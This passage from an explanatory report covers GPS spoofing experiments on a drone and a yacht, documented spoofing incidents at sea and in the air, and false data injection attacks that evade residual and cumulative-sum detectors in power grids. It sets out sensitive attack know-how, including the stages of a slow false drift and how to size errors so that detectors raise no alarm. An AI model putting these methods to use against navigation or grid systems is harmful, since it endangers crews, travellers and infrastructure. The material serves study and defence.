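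The same happens with real satellites. Psiaki and colleagues report that their spoofer shifts all the signals together, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, time or both while the residuals stay small. Like voting among duplicate sensors, RAIM relies on faults being independent, but a single transmitter that imitates every satellite can make all the distances wrong in matching ways.

RAIM can still help when only some of the signals are forged, as in two of the 2014 trials. Nine satellites were visible. Forging the signals of seven made the yacht appear to climb into the air, and forging four was enough to give its receiver a false altitude. Psiaki and colleagues suggest that RAIM might detect a partial forgery because the genuine distances would conflict with the forged ones. But the conflict alone doesn't show which signals are genuine, and if seven forged signals are consistent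 with one another, the two genuine ones will appear faulty.

### The helicopter at White Sands

The Texas researchers tested their spoofer on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmodified helicopter about 1.5 metres long, similar to those that police forces fly. It held its position automatically, hovering about 18 metres above the ground and 620 metres from the transmitter.

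Once the counterfeit signals had taken over the receiver, the researchers made them indicate that the helicopter was rising. The flight controller corrected for the supposed climb by putting the helicopter into a dive. This was the same kind of error as in the gas tank with the drifting pressure sensor. A safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter from flying out of control.

The helicopter had sensors besides GPS, including an altimeter, a magnetometer and an inertial unit that measured its motion. Its navigation filter ignored the GPS height and measured height directly only with the altimeter. But the filter used the GPS vertical speed to predict changes in height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter, so a false speed could pull the height estimate away from the truth even though the altimeter was working. An independent sensor gives limited protection if the system blends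 its readings with false ones instead of using them to reject the false ones.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, consider a drone captured when the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. To steer the drone after capture, the attacker must track its true position to within metres, because the autopilot's own estimate is now false, and must also predict how the autopilot will respond and guess what path it is set to follow. They claim only short-term control in three dimensions, and conclude that making a drone crash is not difficult but that fine control certainly is. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022) reports a similar result for commercial drones from DJI and Autel, which were still vulnerable but could be completely controlled only by carefully adjusting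 the signals in real time.

### The yacht that corrected a false error

Andrew Schofield, captain of the yacht White Rose of Drachs, heard Todd Humphreys speak about the drone test in 2013 and challenged him to try something bigger. That June, the researchers joined Schofield on a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes and carried out the yacht test in international waters about 30 miles off Italy.

A ship is in some ways an easier target than a drone. Humphreys explains in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that an attacker must continuously know the target's true position to control it precisely, and radar can track a ship much more easily than a small aircraft. The spoofer was on the yacht's upper deck during the test. Humphreys said this was for convenience and that the attack would have worked from miles away, but the experiment did not demonstrate that.

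The crew were following a straight line on an electronic chart. To move the yacht to the right of that line, an attacker can forge signals that show it drifting slowly to the left, as if pushed by a current. The crew then steer right until the chart shows the yacht back on the line. Because the drift was false, the correction takes the yacht off course by the same amount. If the false drift continues, the crew keep correcting for it, and the chart shows normal progress throughout.

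Bhatti and Humphreys divided the test into three stages. They first simulated a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second, about one knot, until the yacht was 200 metres from its intended track. This stage takes less than seven minutes, and a ship travelling at 15 knots can cancel the drift by changing its heading less than four degrees. They then raised the false drift to 2 metres per second until the displacement reached 700 metres. Finally, they stopped the drift, which left the yacht on a track parallel to the one on its chart. The Radionavigation Lab's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026), from Humphreys' laboratory, says that the yacht went a mile off course, but Bhatti and Humphreys' figure of about 700 metres is more reliable.

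The yacht's wake curved noticeably while the chart showed a straight line, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*. Humphreys said everyone on board could feel the ship turn, but no navigation alarm sounded. The captain and crew knew about the experiment in advance, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, but they were out of sight of land and the changes were too subtle for them to detect.

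The yacht's equipment raised no alarm partly because of what it was set up to check. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through their own detector, which compared the GPS position with a prediction every 250 seconds. The yacht's speed log, which measures speed through the water, was not working, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. They tried five starting times for the comparisons. The detector missed the slow stage in all five cases, but in four it caught the fast stage before the yacht was 700 metres off track. The test is good evidence that a slow drift can go undetected, but it does not show that a ship must fail to notice a fast one.

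### Why a slow false drift looks like a current

A ship can estimate its position without satellites by starting from a known point and applying its compass heading and its speed through the water. This is dead reckoning. It gradually goes wrong because wind and currents also move the ship, and most ships do not measure these effects directly. Instead, the navigator or the navigation computer infers them by comparing dead reckoning with GPS:

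estimated current = velocity from GPS − velocity through the water

If a forged signal adds a false drift to the GPS velocity, the estimated current changes by that amount. A real current of 0.5 metres per second and a false drift of the same size produce identical readings from the compass, the speed log and GPS. Only prior knowledge of the local currents can make one explanation more likely than the other.

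Bhatti and Humphreys designed their detector for this problem. A Kalman filter predicts the ship's position from its heading and speed, and allows for a current that varies at random around zero. The detector compares the GPS position with this prediction, using the same kind of squared residual that Murguia and Ruths use for industrial sensors. In their main example, Bhatti and Humphreys set the alarm threshold to allow one false alarm a month.

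The detector's performance depends on how often it runs. A false drift of 0.1 metres per second moves the apparent position by only 10 metres in 100 seconds, which is less than the wind and currents in the model commonly cause. If a check raises no alarm, the filter uses the false position to correct its estimate, so the error carries into the next prediction. Longer intervals make the drift easier to detect, because in 100 minutes it adds up to 600 metres, about twice the typical effect of wind and current over that time. But they also give a faster attacker time to finish before the next check. A drift of 1 metre per second moves the ship 3 kilometres in 50 minutes, so with a check every 100 minutes, half of such attacks would begin and end between two checks.

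For an allowed deviation of 3 kilometres, the best compromise was an interval of about 100 minutes. The researchers considered drifts between 0.1 and 1 metre per second and used the speed that was worst for the ship. Even then, the ship had a 67 percent chance of going more than 3 kilometres off track before an alarm. For allowed deviations of up to 400 metres, the chance of exceeding the limit before an alarm was over 90 percent. It fell to nearly zero only when the allowed deviation reached about 7 kilometres, which is too large to be of much use in a channel or harbour approach.

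These figures average over all possible start times for an attack, because the model assumes that the attacker does not know when the checks happen. An attacker who did know could start a fast drift just after one check and finish before the next. But better information about local currents would make it harder to pass off a false drift as a current, and a navigator willing to accept more false alarms could lower the threshold.

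The researchers also could not find a detector that would remain the best choice against an attacker who knew about it. If the defender designs a detector for one pattern of drift, the attacker can use another. They therefore chose a test that makes no assumption about the pattern and responds to any departure from the model. They doubt that any other detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch a slow attack in time.

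Radar offers a better chance of detecting spoofing near land, because its echoes would no longer line up with the coastline and buoys on the chart. But they often line up badly anyway, since tides change the shoreline and charts are imprecise, so many crews don't compare them or don't trust the result. Farther out, there may be nothing for the radar to detect. Other ships broadcast their positions through the AIS radio system, but those positions normally come from GNSS too, and the broadcasts are easy to falsify.

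Ships carry backups for accidental failures, but Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults". They illustrate the difference with the cruise liner Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. Soon after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose and the unit switched to dead reckoning. The crew did not notice, and the position error grew to 31 kilometres. They misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another and kept trusting the display when a lookout saw blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers then made the warning for a lost signal clearer, and a second GPS unit became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the receiver never loses its signal and the second unit receives the same forged signal.

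## GPS spoofing of ships, aircraft and drones in the field

Investigators of GPS spoofing in the field usually have to infer what was transmitted from the positions that ships and aircraft report, whereas the researchers in the 2013 yacht test knew exactly what they had sent. Since 2016, investigators have found a great deal of spoofing, mostly near Russia and in the waters of the Middle East. Nearly all of it is much cruder than the yacht test: ships' reported positions jump many kilometres in an instant, often onto land, and navigation equipment still accepts them.

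### Jamming, spoofing and false AIS

News reports often use the word "jamming" for spoofing and false AIS broadcasts as well as for jamming itself. In a false AIS broadcast, a crew changes the identity, position or course that its own ship announces by radio, without interfering with satellite signals.

An AIS transponder normally takes its position from the ship's satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship broadcasts the false position. On a tracking website, it looks much like a ship whose crew is deliberately falsifying its position.

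| | The ship's own receiver | Its AIS track | Other receivers nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No position, usually with an alarm | Gaps or erratic positions | Also lose their position |
| Spoofing of the receiver | A false position that appears valid | The same false position | Show false positions at the same time |
| False AIS broadcast | The correct position | A false position or identity | Unaffected |

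Some ships falsify their AIS data to evade the authorities or hide where they have been. MIT Technology Review's *Ghost ships, crop circles, and soft gold* (2019) describes smugglers around Shanghai who carry illegally dredged sand and copy other vessels' AIS identities to get past the authorities. Finland's Coast Guard reported in October 2025 that tankers were falsifying their positions to hide visits to Russia, according to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*.

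Other receivers in the area provide the most useful evidence of spoofing. If one transmitter imitates all the satellites, a ship farther from it receives all the forged signals later by the same amount. The receiver treats an equal delay on every signal as an error in its own clock, so the extra distance does not change the calculated position. Every receiver in range therefore reports the same place. Jamming, a faulty transponder or one dishonest crew cannot easily explain many ships reporting the same spot on land.

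*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) automates this reasoning for global AIS data. It first looks for jumps in position that no ship could make, then keeps only the events in which several vessels show a matching pattern. This kind of filter finds crude spoofing but would miss a false drift of half a metre per second aimed at one ship, as in the first stage of the yacht test. Careful attacks may therefore be scarce in the public record partly because of how investigators search.

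### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

The most famous claim of a careful takeover has the weakest evidence. In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone and showed it on television, largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that month that specialists had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

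Spoofing may have played some part, but nobody has shown that it did, and the public record includes no signal recordings or flight data that could settle the matter. An intact airframe could result from a guided landing or from a drone losing its link and gliding down. The claim also goes well beyond what the Texas researchers later achieved with a small civilian helicopter, which they could push into a dive but not steer finely. The military drone probably also had an encrypted GPS receiver and inertial sensors, and an attacker would have had to overcome both.

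### Ships at a Russian airport

The evidence from the Black Sea in June 2017 is much better because a ship's captain photographed his instruments. *Mass GPS Spoofing Attack in Black Sea?* (Goward, 2017) reproduces his messages to the US Coast Guard. His receiver placed the ship near Gelendzhik airport when it was more than 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) away. The Coast Guard suggested checking for software updates. The captain replied that the equipment had passed its self-tests and that more than 20 ships in the area had the same problem, which three of them had confirmed to him by radio.

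His photograph of the receiver's information screen listed the antenna as 39 metres under water and showed the same high signal strength for every satellite. Signals from real satellites normally differ in strength because the satellites are at different angles and distances. The screen also showed that 97 percent of data words were garbled, when less than 10 percent is normal. His radar display showed AIS symbols for ships where the radar detected nothing. The receiver still rated its position "Safe within 100m".

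The US Maritime Administration's alert, *2017-005A-Black Sea-GPS Interference* (2017), called the incident unconfirmed. A later advisory, reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *US MARAD* (2017), said that more than 20 other vessels had reported the same interference, including an incorrect signal. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Black Sea Spoofing*, Todd Humphreys, who led the yacht test, said the evidence "points strongly to a spoofing attack". The case for spoofing is strong, but Goward could only guess who was responsible and why.

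*Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a study by the Washington research group C4ADS, searched AIS records for ships at sea that reported positions at civilian airports. It counted 9,883 suspected instances of spoofing on 1,311 vessels between February 2016 and November 2018. Earlier public reports had identified at most about 450 vessels. About 80 percent of the instances (7,910) involved ships outside Russian territorial waters. To exclude faulty transponders, the analysts checked tracks by hand and compared them with those of other ships.

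Most brief spoofing episodes in remote places coincided with visits by President Putin. In September 2017, for example, ships near a shipyard outside Vladivostok reported false positions within minutes of his speech there. Longer episodes occurred near government residences. C4ADS found that 90 percent of events occurred between 6:00 and 22:00, which is two thirds of the day. That is consistent with protecting people who travel by day, though C4ADS notes that the operators may simply have switched the equipment off at night.

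The spoofers probably chose an airport because many commercial drones contain software that stops them from flying near airports. A drone that accepts a forged airport position will land or leave, which protects whoever is nearby. C4ADS calls this denial-of-service spoofing, because the user usually notices it at once, and distinguishes it from deception spoofing, which fools both the receiver and its user. If C4ADS is right, the spoofers did not need to make the forgery believable to a ship's crew, and the ships were affected only because they were within range.

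These counts may miss spoofing where few ships sail, because it would leave few traces in AIS. More than 94 percent of the events were near Gelendzhik, Sochi and Saint Petersburg, which are all busy with shipping. The link to Russia's presidential guard service is an inference from places and dates. The evidence from Syria is more direct, because a receiver on the International Space Station recorded the interference itself on three days in spring 2018. University of Texas researchers traced the signals to Russia's Khmeimim airbase using the Doppler shift, the change in frequency as the station moved past. The signals carried blank or invalid navigation data. C4ADS estimates that aircraft near the transmitter would receive them 500 times more strongly than real GPS signals.

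### The circles at Shanghai

In July 2019 the captain of the container ship Manukai, arriving at Shanghai, saw another ship on his AIS display move up the channel, vanish, reappear at the dock and move again. Through binoculars he saw that the ship had been at the dock the whole time. Later, both of the Manukai's GPS units lost their signals and its AIS transponder failed. On the worst day that month, nearly 300 vessels had false positions, according to MIT Technology Review.

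The ships appeared to jump every few minutes between places on large rings beside the river, rather than gathering at one point. To check whether faulty ship equipment could be the cause, C4ADS analysts looked at data from Strava, an app that cyclists use to record their rides. The same rings appeared there, which makes a fault in marine equipment, or false AIS broadcasts, a poor explanation.

Satellite receivers at Shanghai were clearly giving false positions, but Humphreys could not work out how the spoofer did it. A single transmitter should make every receiver report the same position at a given moment, but these reported different ones. SkyTruth (2019), an environmental group that analyses satellite data, found similar rings at other Chinese sites, mostly oil terminals. It suggested that the spoofing was part of a general security system or an attempt to hide imports of Iranian oil,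 but it had no evidence to decide between them, and the method and operator remained unknown.

MIT Technology Review also describes a collision on the river in June 2019 that sent the freighter New Glory into the bank. The ship had reported false positions at least five times in the previous six months, but there is no evidence that it was doing so at the time of the accident.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

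On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah on its way from Sudan. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that two maritime data companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, attributed the accident to GPS interference. A Pole Star executive called the attack "unsophisticated" and referred to it as "jamming", but he described fake signals that the receiver accepted as genuine, which is spoofing.

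The Antonia's AIS data show large jumps and at one point place the ship about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Other ships in the Red Sea had reported interference the day before. Together, these reports are good evidence that the ship's receiver gave false positions.

The cause of the grounding is less certain. AIS data show what the ship broadcast, but not what the bridge officers saw, believed or did. No crew would steer by a position 80 kilometres inland. If spoofing caused the grounding, the receiver must also have given smaller, more believable errors, or the jumps must have disrupted the autopilot or distracted the crew at a bad moment. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed the cause. BIMCO, an international association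 of shipowners, writes that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to satellite interference and estimates their combined cost at about 100 million dollars.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

Ukraine openly acknowledges using spoofing as an air defence. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, wrote in November 2023 about a national electronic warfare system called Pokrova that could suppress satellite navigation and substitute false signals. Long-range attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed rely on satellite navigation to correct the growing errors of their inertial sensors, so a false position can send one away from its target. Diverting a drone is much easier than capturing and landing it, because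 the defender doesn't have to choose where it goes.

Official statements are good evidence that Ukraine uses spoofing, but they do not show how well it works. Ukraine's air force has regularly counted some drones as lost or suppressed rather than shot down. Those categories can include jammed drones, drones that broke down and cheap decoys that ran out of fuel, so the counts do not give a success rate for spoofing.

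### The record up to late 2026

The largest recent outbreak of GPS interference began on 28 February 2026 with the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites figures from the data company Windward that more than 1,100 ships were affected within a day. Some ships falsely appeared to be at airports, and one group at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 vessels and 1,735 events up to 3 March, most of them three to four hours long. The two companies evidently count differently, since Windward found more ships in a day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four.

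Iran may not have been the only source of false signals. Analysts in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* suggest that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have transmitted them to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons.

Lee Willcox-Jones of the Satellite Applications Catapult, a technology centre, told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). The figure presumably includes ships at anchor or under way in the wider Gulf, because far fewer pass through the strait. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, gives a 2025 average of about 138 a day, and traffic in 2026 was far lower.

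UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval office that collects ships' reports, stated in August that interference reports were below their March peak. But it also put traffic through the strait about 90 percent below normal, so fewer ships were there to report interference. In September the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) described interference in the Gulf as recurring and consistent with earlier reports. By 12 November, JMIC (2026) said interference had increased but gave no number.

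Windward counted more than 180 affected vessels in the Red Sea in the first quarter of 2025, mainly near Sudan. JMIC's November 2026 update mentions only possible periodic interference in the northern Red Sea. It describes localized disruptions in the eastern Mediterranean as persistent but rates the threat to ships there as low because no attacks have occurred.

The longest series of interference counts for the Baltic comes from aviation. Sweden's Transport Agency recorded 55 incidents affecting civil aircraft in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in 2025 by late August, according to The Insider. SpaceWar gives the same figure for 2025 but dates it to 18 August. The agency counts jamming and spoofing together. It traced the interference to Russian territory. In July 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization urged Russia to stop, according to Polskie Radio (2025).

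Traficom, Finland's transport agency, reported in *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* that observations of interference had clearly increased since February 2026 and included some spoofing. Part of the spring increase is seasonal, because radio waves travel farther in spring weather. On the southern side of the Baltic, two monitoring stations run by a Polish company recorded interference for 11.39 percent of June 2026, or about 82 hours, according to DailyMare's *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet*.

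PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that Windward's worldwide average for the third quarter of 2026 was 5,131 jamming incidents a day, less than one percent more than in the previous quarter. These figures show that interference is common and persistent. They cannot be added together or ranked by region, because one source counts ships, another counts events and a third counts pilots' reports.

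### Why equipment accepts impossible positions

Most of these forgeries would fail a simple check of whether the reported speed or position is possible. A ship that appears to move 50 kilometres in ten minutes would need a speed of about 160 knots. *GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Schneier, 2017) quotes Goward on large tankers with a top speed of 15 knots whose AIS reported 60 to 65 knots for an hour. In the Black Sea, a rule that a ship's antenna must be over water, not land, would have exposed the false position.

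Faragher explains in Yachting Monthly that transmitters in conflict zones first jam a receiver, then send a stronger counterfeit signal that it picks up when it searches for a new one. The Texas researchers instead took over the receiver gradually. Faragher says the vast majority of current receivers are vulnerable to the jamming method.

The interruption also weakens a speed check. A 15-knot ship can travel 28 kilometres during an hour without a position, so a check that allows for elapsed time must accept a jump of that size. A check that restarts after each loss of signal would accept any jump, because it has no earlier position for comparison. Once the receiver consistently reports a position at an airport, that false position barely moves, so later speed checks pass. The rating "Safe within 100m" gave no protection either, since such an accuracy estimate, like RAIM, mainly reflects how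 well the signals agree with each other.

Some forgeries in 2026 were less obvious. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler reports in *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) that the tracking service MarineTraffic noticed the deception because the tracks disagreed with the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from a compass, which false satellite signals do not affect.

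Many ship instruments besides the GPS receiver depend on satellite signals. The Manukai carried a second GPS unit as a backup, but both units failed, along with the AIS transponder and an emergency distress system that needed a GPS position. Traficom warns that signal disruptions can make autopilots malfunction and says such disruptions have already caused near misses in the Gulf of Finland. If several screens all show the output of one spoofed receiver, an officer comparing them may think they confirm one another.

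Crews also get used to interference. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) describes it as a "routine issue" from the Red Sea to the Arabian Gulf, to which shipping has learned to adjust. A crew that has seen its ship's displayed position jump ashore dozens of times has good reason to silence the alarm, and may then pay less attention to a smaller error that matters. This could plausibly lead to an accident, but none described here clearly had that cause. By contrast, Humphreys says that captains and pilots seldom double-check GPS when it shows no fault, because it has been so reliable.

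### Ground warnings and clocks in aircraft

A modern ground proximity warning system compares an aircraft's position and height with a stored terrain map, and it usually relies on GPS for at least part of the position and height data. If forged signals make the aircraft appear too low or beside a mountain, the system can issue a "pull up" warning when nothing is near. In 2024 a working group convened by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, collected reports of such warnings, some of which occurred long after the aircraft had left the area of interference.

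A false position over flat ground could also suppress a genuine warning. Pilots who get repeated false alarms may ignore the system or switch off its terrain function, which leaves them without its warnings near mountains. The older part of the system measures height above the ground by radio rather than GPS, so it keeps working, but it gives less notice of steep terrain ahead.

Satellite receivers also set aircraft clocks, and a wrong date can cause problems that last after the true signal returns. Encrypted communications rely on digital certificates that are valid only between certain dates, so a clock that jumps forward by years makes valid certificates appear expired. In August 2024, Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners described a case in which the clocks on a Western airline's aircraft jumped forward by years during spoofing, cutting off its encrypted digital communications.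 The airline had to ground the aircraft for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand.

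## Crafted readings that pass the consistency test

RAIM, the consistency check in satellite receivers, cannot detect a forged position when all the forged distances agree with one another. Any system that checks its sensors by testing whether their readings fit a model has the same weakness. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved this for power grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. In the attack they called false data injection, someone who knows the grid's model alters several meters together so that the false readings fit it exactly as well as the genuine ones did. An attacker who cannot achieve a perfect fit can still keep the errors just below the alarm threshold, and in some systems those small errors add up.

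### How a control centre checks its meters

A transmission grid consists of power lines and the points where they meet, called buses. Operators need to know the voltages at all the buses to judge whether a line is near its limit, or what would happen if a generator failed. A computer calculates these voltages from meter readings of the power flowing along the lines and entering or leaving the grid at each bus, a process called state estimation.

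In a common simplified model, the unknowns are the voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends, so the whole grid fits into one linear equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the list of random meter errors. H is a table with m rows and n columns. Each row shows how the angles affect one meter's reading, and its entries depend on which lines connect which buses and on the electrical properties of those lines.

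Grids have more meters than unknowns, so noisy readings never fit the equation perfectly. The computer therefore finds the angles that fit best, giving accurate meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped, and W holds the weights, each equal to one divided by the variance of a meter's error. The estimate x̂ implies readings of Hx̂, so the residual is z − Hx̂. The computer reports bad data if the residual's length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ.

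Power engineers had long known that several meters could be wrong in related ways, and had developed methods to identify them. According to Liu and colleagues, all of those methods relied on the same residual test to detect that anything was wrong, so they miss any error that leaves the residual unchanged.

### The proof

Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, with zeros for the meters left alone. The attacker picks any change c in the estimated state and sets a = Hc, which is how much the readings would change if the true state changed by c.

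To shorten the algebra, write K for (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, so that the estimate is x̂ = Kz. Multiplying K by H gives (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH), which cancels to 1 (strictly, the identity matrix). Therefore:

new estimate = K(z + Hc) = Kz + KHc = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings shift the estimate by c but leave every meter's residual unchanged. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the false readings pass whenever the genuine ones would have passed. The proof holds for c of any size.

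A grid with three meters and two unknowns is enough to show this. The first meter measures x₁, the second measures x₂, and the third measures their sum. The true values of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 20, all meters have equal weight, and for simplicity there is no noise.

| | First meter | Second meter | Third meter | Estimate of x₁ | Estimate of x₂ | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
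| Accidental error on the first meter | 10.5 | 20 | 30 | 10.33 | 19.83 | 0.29 |
| Attacker alters the first and third | 10.5 | 20 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 20 | 0 |

In the accidental case, the first two readings add up to 30.5, but the third is 30. The best fit spreads the 0.5 difference equally, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 0.167, and the length of the residual is √(3 × 0.167²), or 0.29. If the meters had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, an alarm limit of 0.2 would rarely give a false alarm and would catch this fault about 96 percent of the time.

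The attacker wants to shift x₁ by 0.5 and leave x₂ alone, so c = (0.5, 0) and Hc = (0.5, 0, 0.5). The three readings then agree perfectly. The attack moves the estimate of x₁ by the full 0.5, while the accident moved it by only 0.33 because the third meter's reading was genuine.

Any combination of errors on three meters is a point in three-dimensional space, and the errors of the form Hc make up a plane in that space. The residual measures only the distance from this plane. The test works well against accidental errors because they almost never land exactly on the plane, but it fails completely against this attack because the attacker can choose any point on it.

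The largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested has 1,122 meters and 300 columns in H. If all meters are equally accurate and an error is equally likely to point in any direction, on average about 73 percent of its squared length appears in the residual (1 − 300/1,122). Adding meters raises that share and makes accidental errors easier to detect. But there are still 300 independent directions in which an error doesn't change the residual, although an attacker may have to alter more meters to use them.

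### How many meters an attacker must alter

The proof assumes the attacker can change any meter, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, and the journal version of their paper (2011) gives the fullest results. The table shows how many of the largest grid's 1,122 meters an attacker would have to alter if free to choose which ones.

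| Attacker's aim | Meters altered |
|---|---|
| Make any part of the estimate wrong | 4 |
| Give one chosen angle a chosen error | at most 27 |
| The same, with all other angles left correct | fewer than 40, typically about 10 |
| Give ten chosen angles chosen errors, with all others left correct | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were also enough in each of the smaller grids, because most entries in H are zero. A bus at the end of a single line directly affects only the power at that bus, the power at its neighbour and the flow at the two ends of the line. An attacker can falsify that bus's angle by changing those four readings consistently, and the other readings will still fit them.

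An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise is much less likely to find an undetectable attack. Liu and colleagues picked meters at random and checked whether any undetectable attack was possible using only those. With access to 30 percent of the meters, an attack existed in about 60 percent of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10 percent on the 118-bus grid. An attack almost always existed with 40 percent of the meters in the larger grid and 60 percent in the smaller. They ran only 100 trials for each number of meters, so these percentages could be off by several points.

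Precise attacks were harder still. To have more than a 60 percent chance of introducing a chosen error into one chosen angle, the attacker needed about 70 percent of the meters in each grid. If all other angles had to stay correct, an attacker with a random set of 700 meters in the 300-bus grid could falsify only 13 to 16 of its angles.

An attacker who picks the weakest place in the largest grid needs four meters, while one who picks meters at random needs more than 300 for a reasonable chance of success. A risk estimate based on random failures would not account for this weakness, because the chance that those four meters fail by accident with exactly matching errors is close to zero.

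### Objections and later replies

The attacker needs to know H, which depends on which lines are in service. Maintenance and breakdowns change this often, and normally only the control centre has the current information. The attacker also has to reach the right meters or intercept their readings, and many of the meters are inside protected substations. The linear model is also only an approximation, and it becomes less accurate in large grids.

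Liu and colleagues raised these objections themselves and became more cautious in their claims. In 2009 they warned that errors might grow in later calculations and lead to blackouts over large areas. In 2011 they wrote that experienced operators might notice the anomalies, and that real-world constraints meant the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

Later work weakened the objection about nonlinearity. The more accurate model is z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function instead of a table of constants. The attacker can replace Hc with h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), the change in readings that this model predicts when the state changes by c. The residual at x̂ + c then equals the original residual, so the best fit to the false readings is at least as good as the original fit. The attacker must now know the current state as well as the model, at least in the part of the grid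 under attack.

In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) constructed an undetectable attack of this kind and studied its effects on the grid. The false readings made demand appear to have moved between locations. Like the yacht's crew, the operators would respond sensibly to the false data, adjusting the generators to suit the apparent demand. In simulations, this adjustment could overload transmission lines.

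Keeping the grid model secret is weak protection against an attacker who can already read enough of the meters. Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* that an attacker can learn a grid's layout and electrical properties from measured power flows. The attack in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) uses synchronized measurements from inside the area under attack instead of the grid's technical data.

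A newer simulation by Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), reported in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, combines several of these restrictions. The attacker had no model of the grid and no information about its detectors, and could read and change only the compromised sensors, which ranged from 10 to 100 percent of those installed. A neural network learned from past readings roughly how power and voltage vary together, and used those relationships to produce believable changes.

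On a 300-bus grid with the nonlinear model, these attacks passed the usual residual test about 83 percent of the time, so a learned approximation of H appears to be good enough for most attacks but not all. Islam and colleagues say their method does not guarantee evasion. Their attacker also starts with control of the compromised sensors, so the difficulty of getting that control remains the best of the original objections.

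### How small errors add up

The journal version of the 2009 paper also covers attackers who cannot reach enough meters for a perfect match but can use the tolerance that engineers leave for noise. If the residual from the genuine readings is well below the threshold, the attacker can add errors that fit the model imperfectly, as long as the residual stays below the threshold. The size of these errors is limited in proportion to the unused tolerance, unlike errors that match the model perfectly, which can be any size.

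That limit applies to a single calculation. In a process that a controller reads every second, the attacker can use the tolerance again with every reading. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum like the one that Murguia and Ruths describe. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, analyse a version that uses the size of the residual instead of its square:

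S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |residual| − δ)

As before, an alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ is somewhat larger than the normal average of the quantity being added.

An attacker who knows δ and τ can calculate exactly how much error to add. One large residual can bring S up to the threshold. After that, a residual of exactly δ adds δ and loses δ at every step, so S stays where it is and no alarm ever sounds. Over N readings, the residuals can therefore add up to

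τ + N × δ

without an alarm. With a test that looks at each reading separately and has a limit L, they can add up to N × L.

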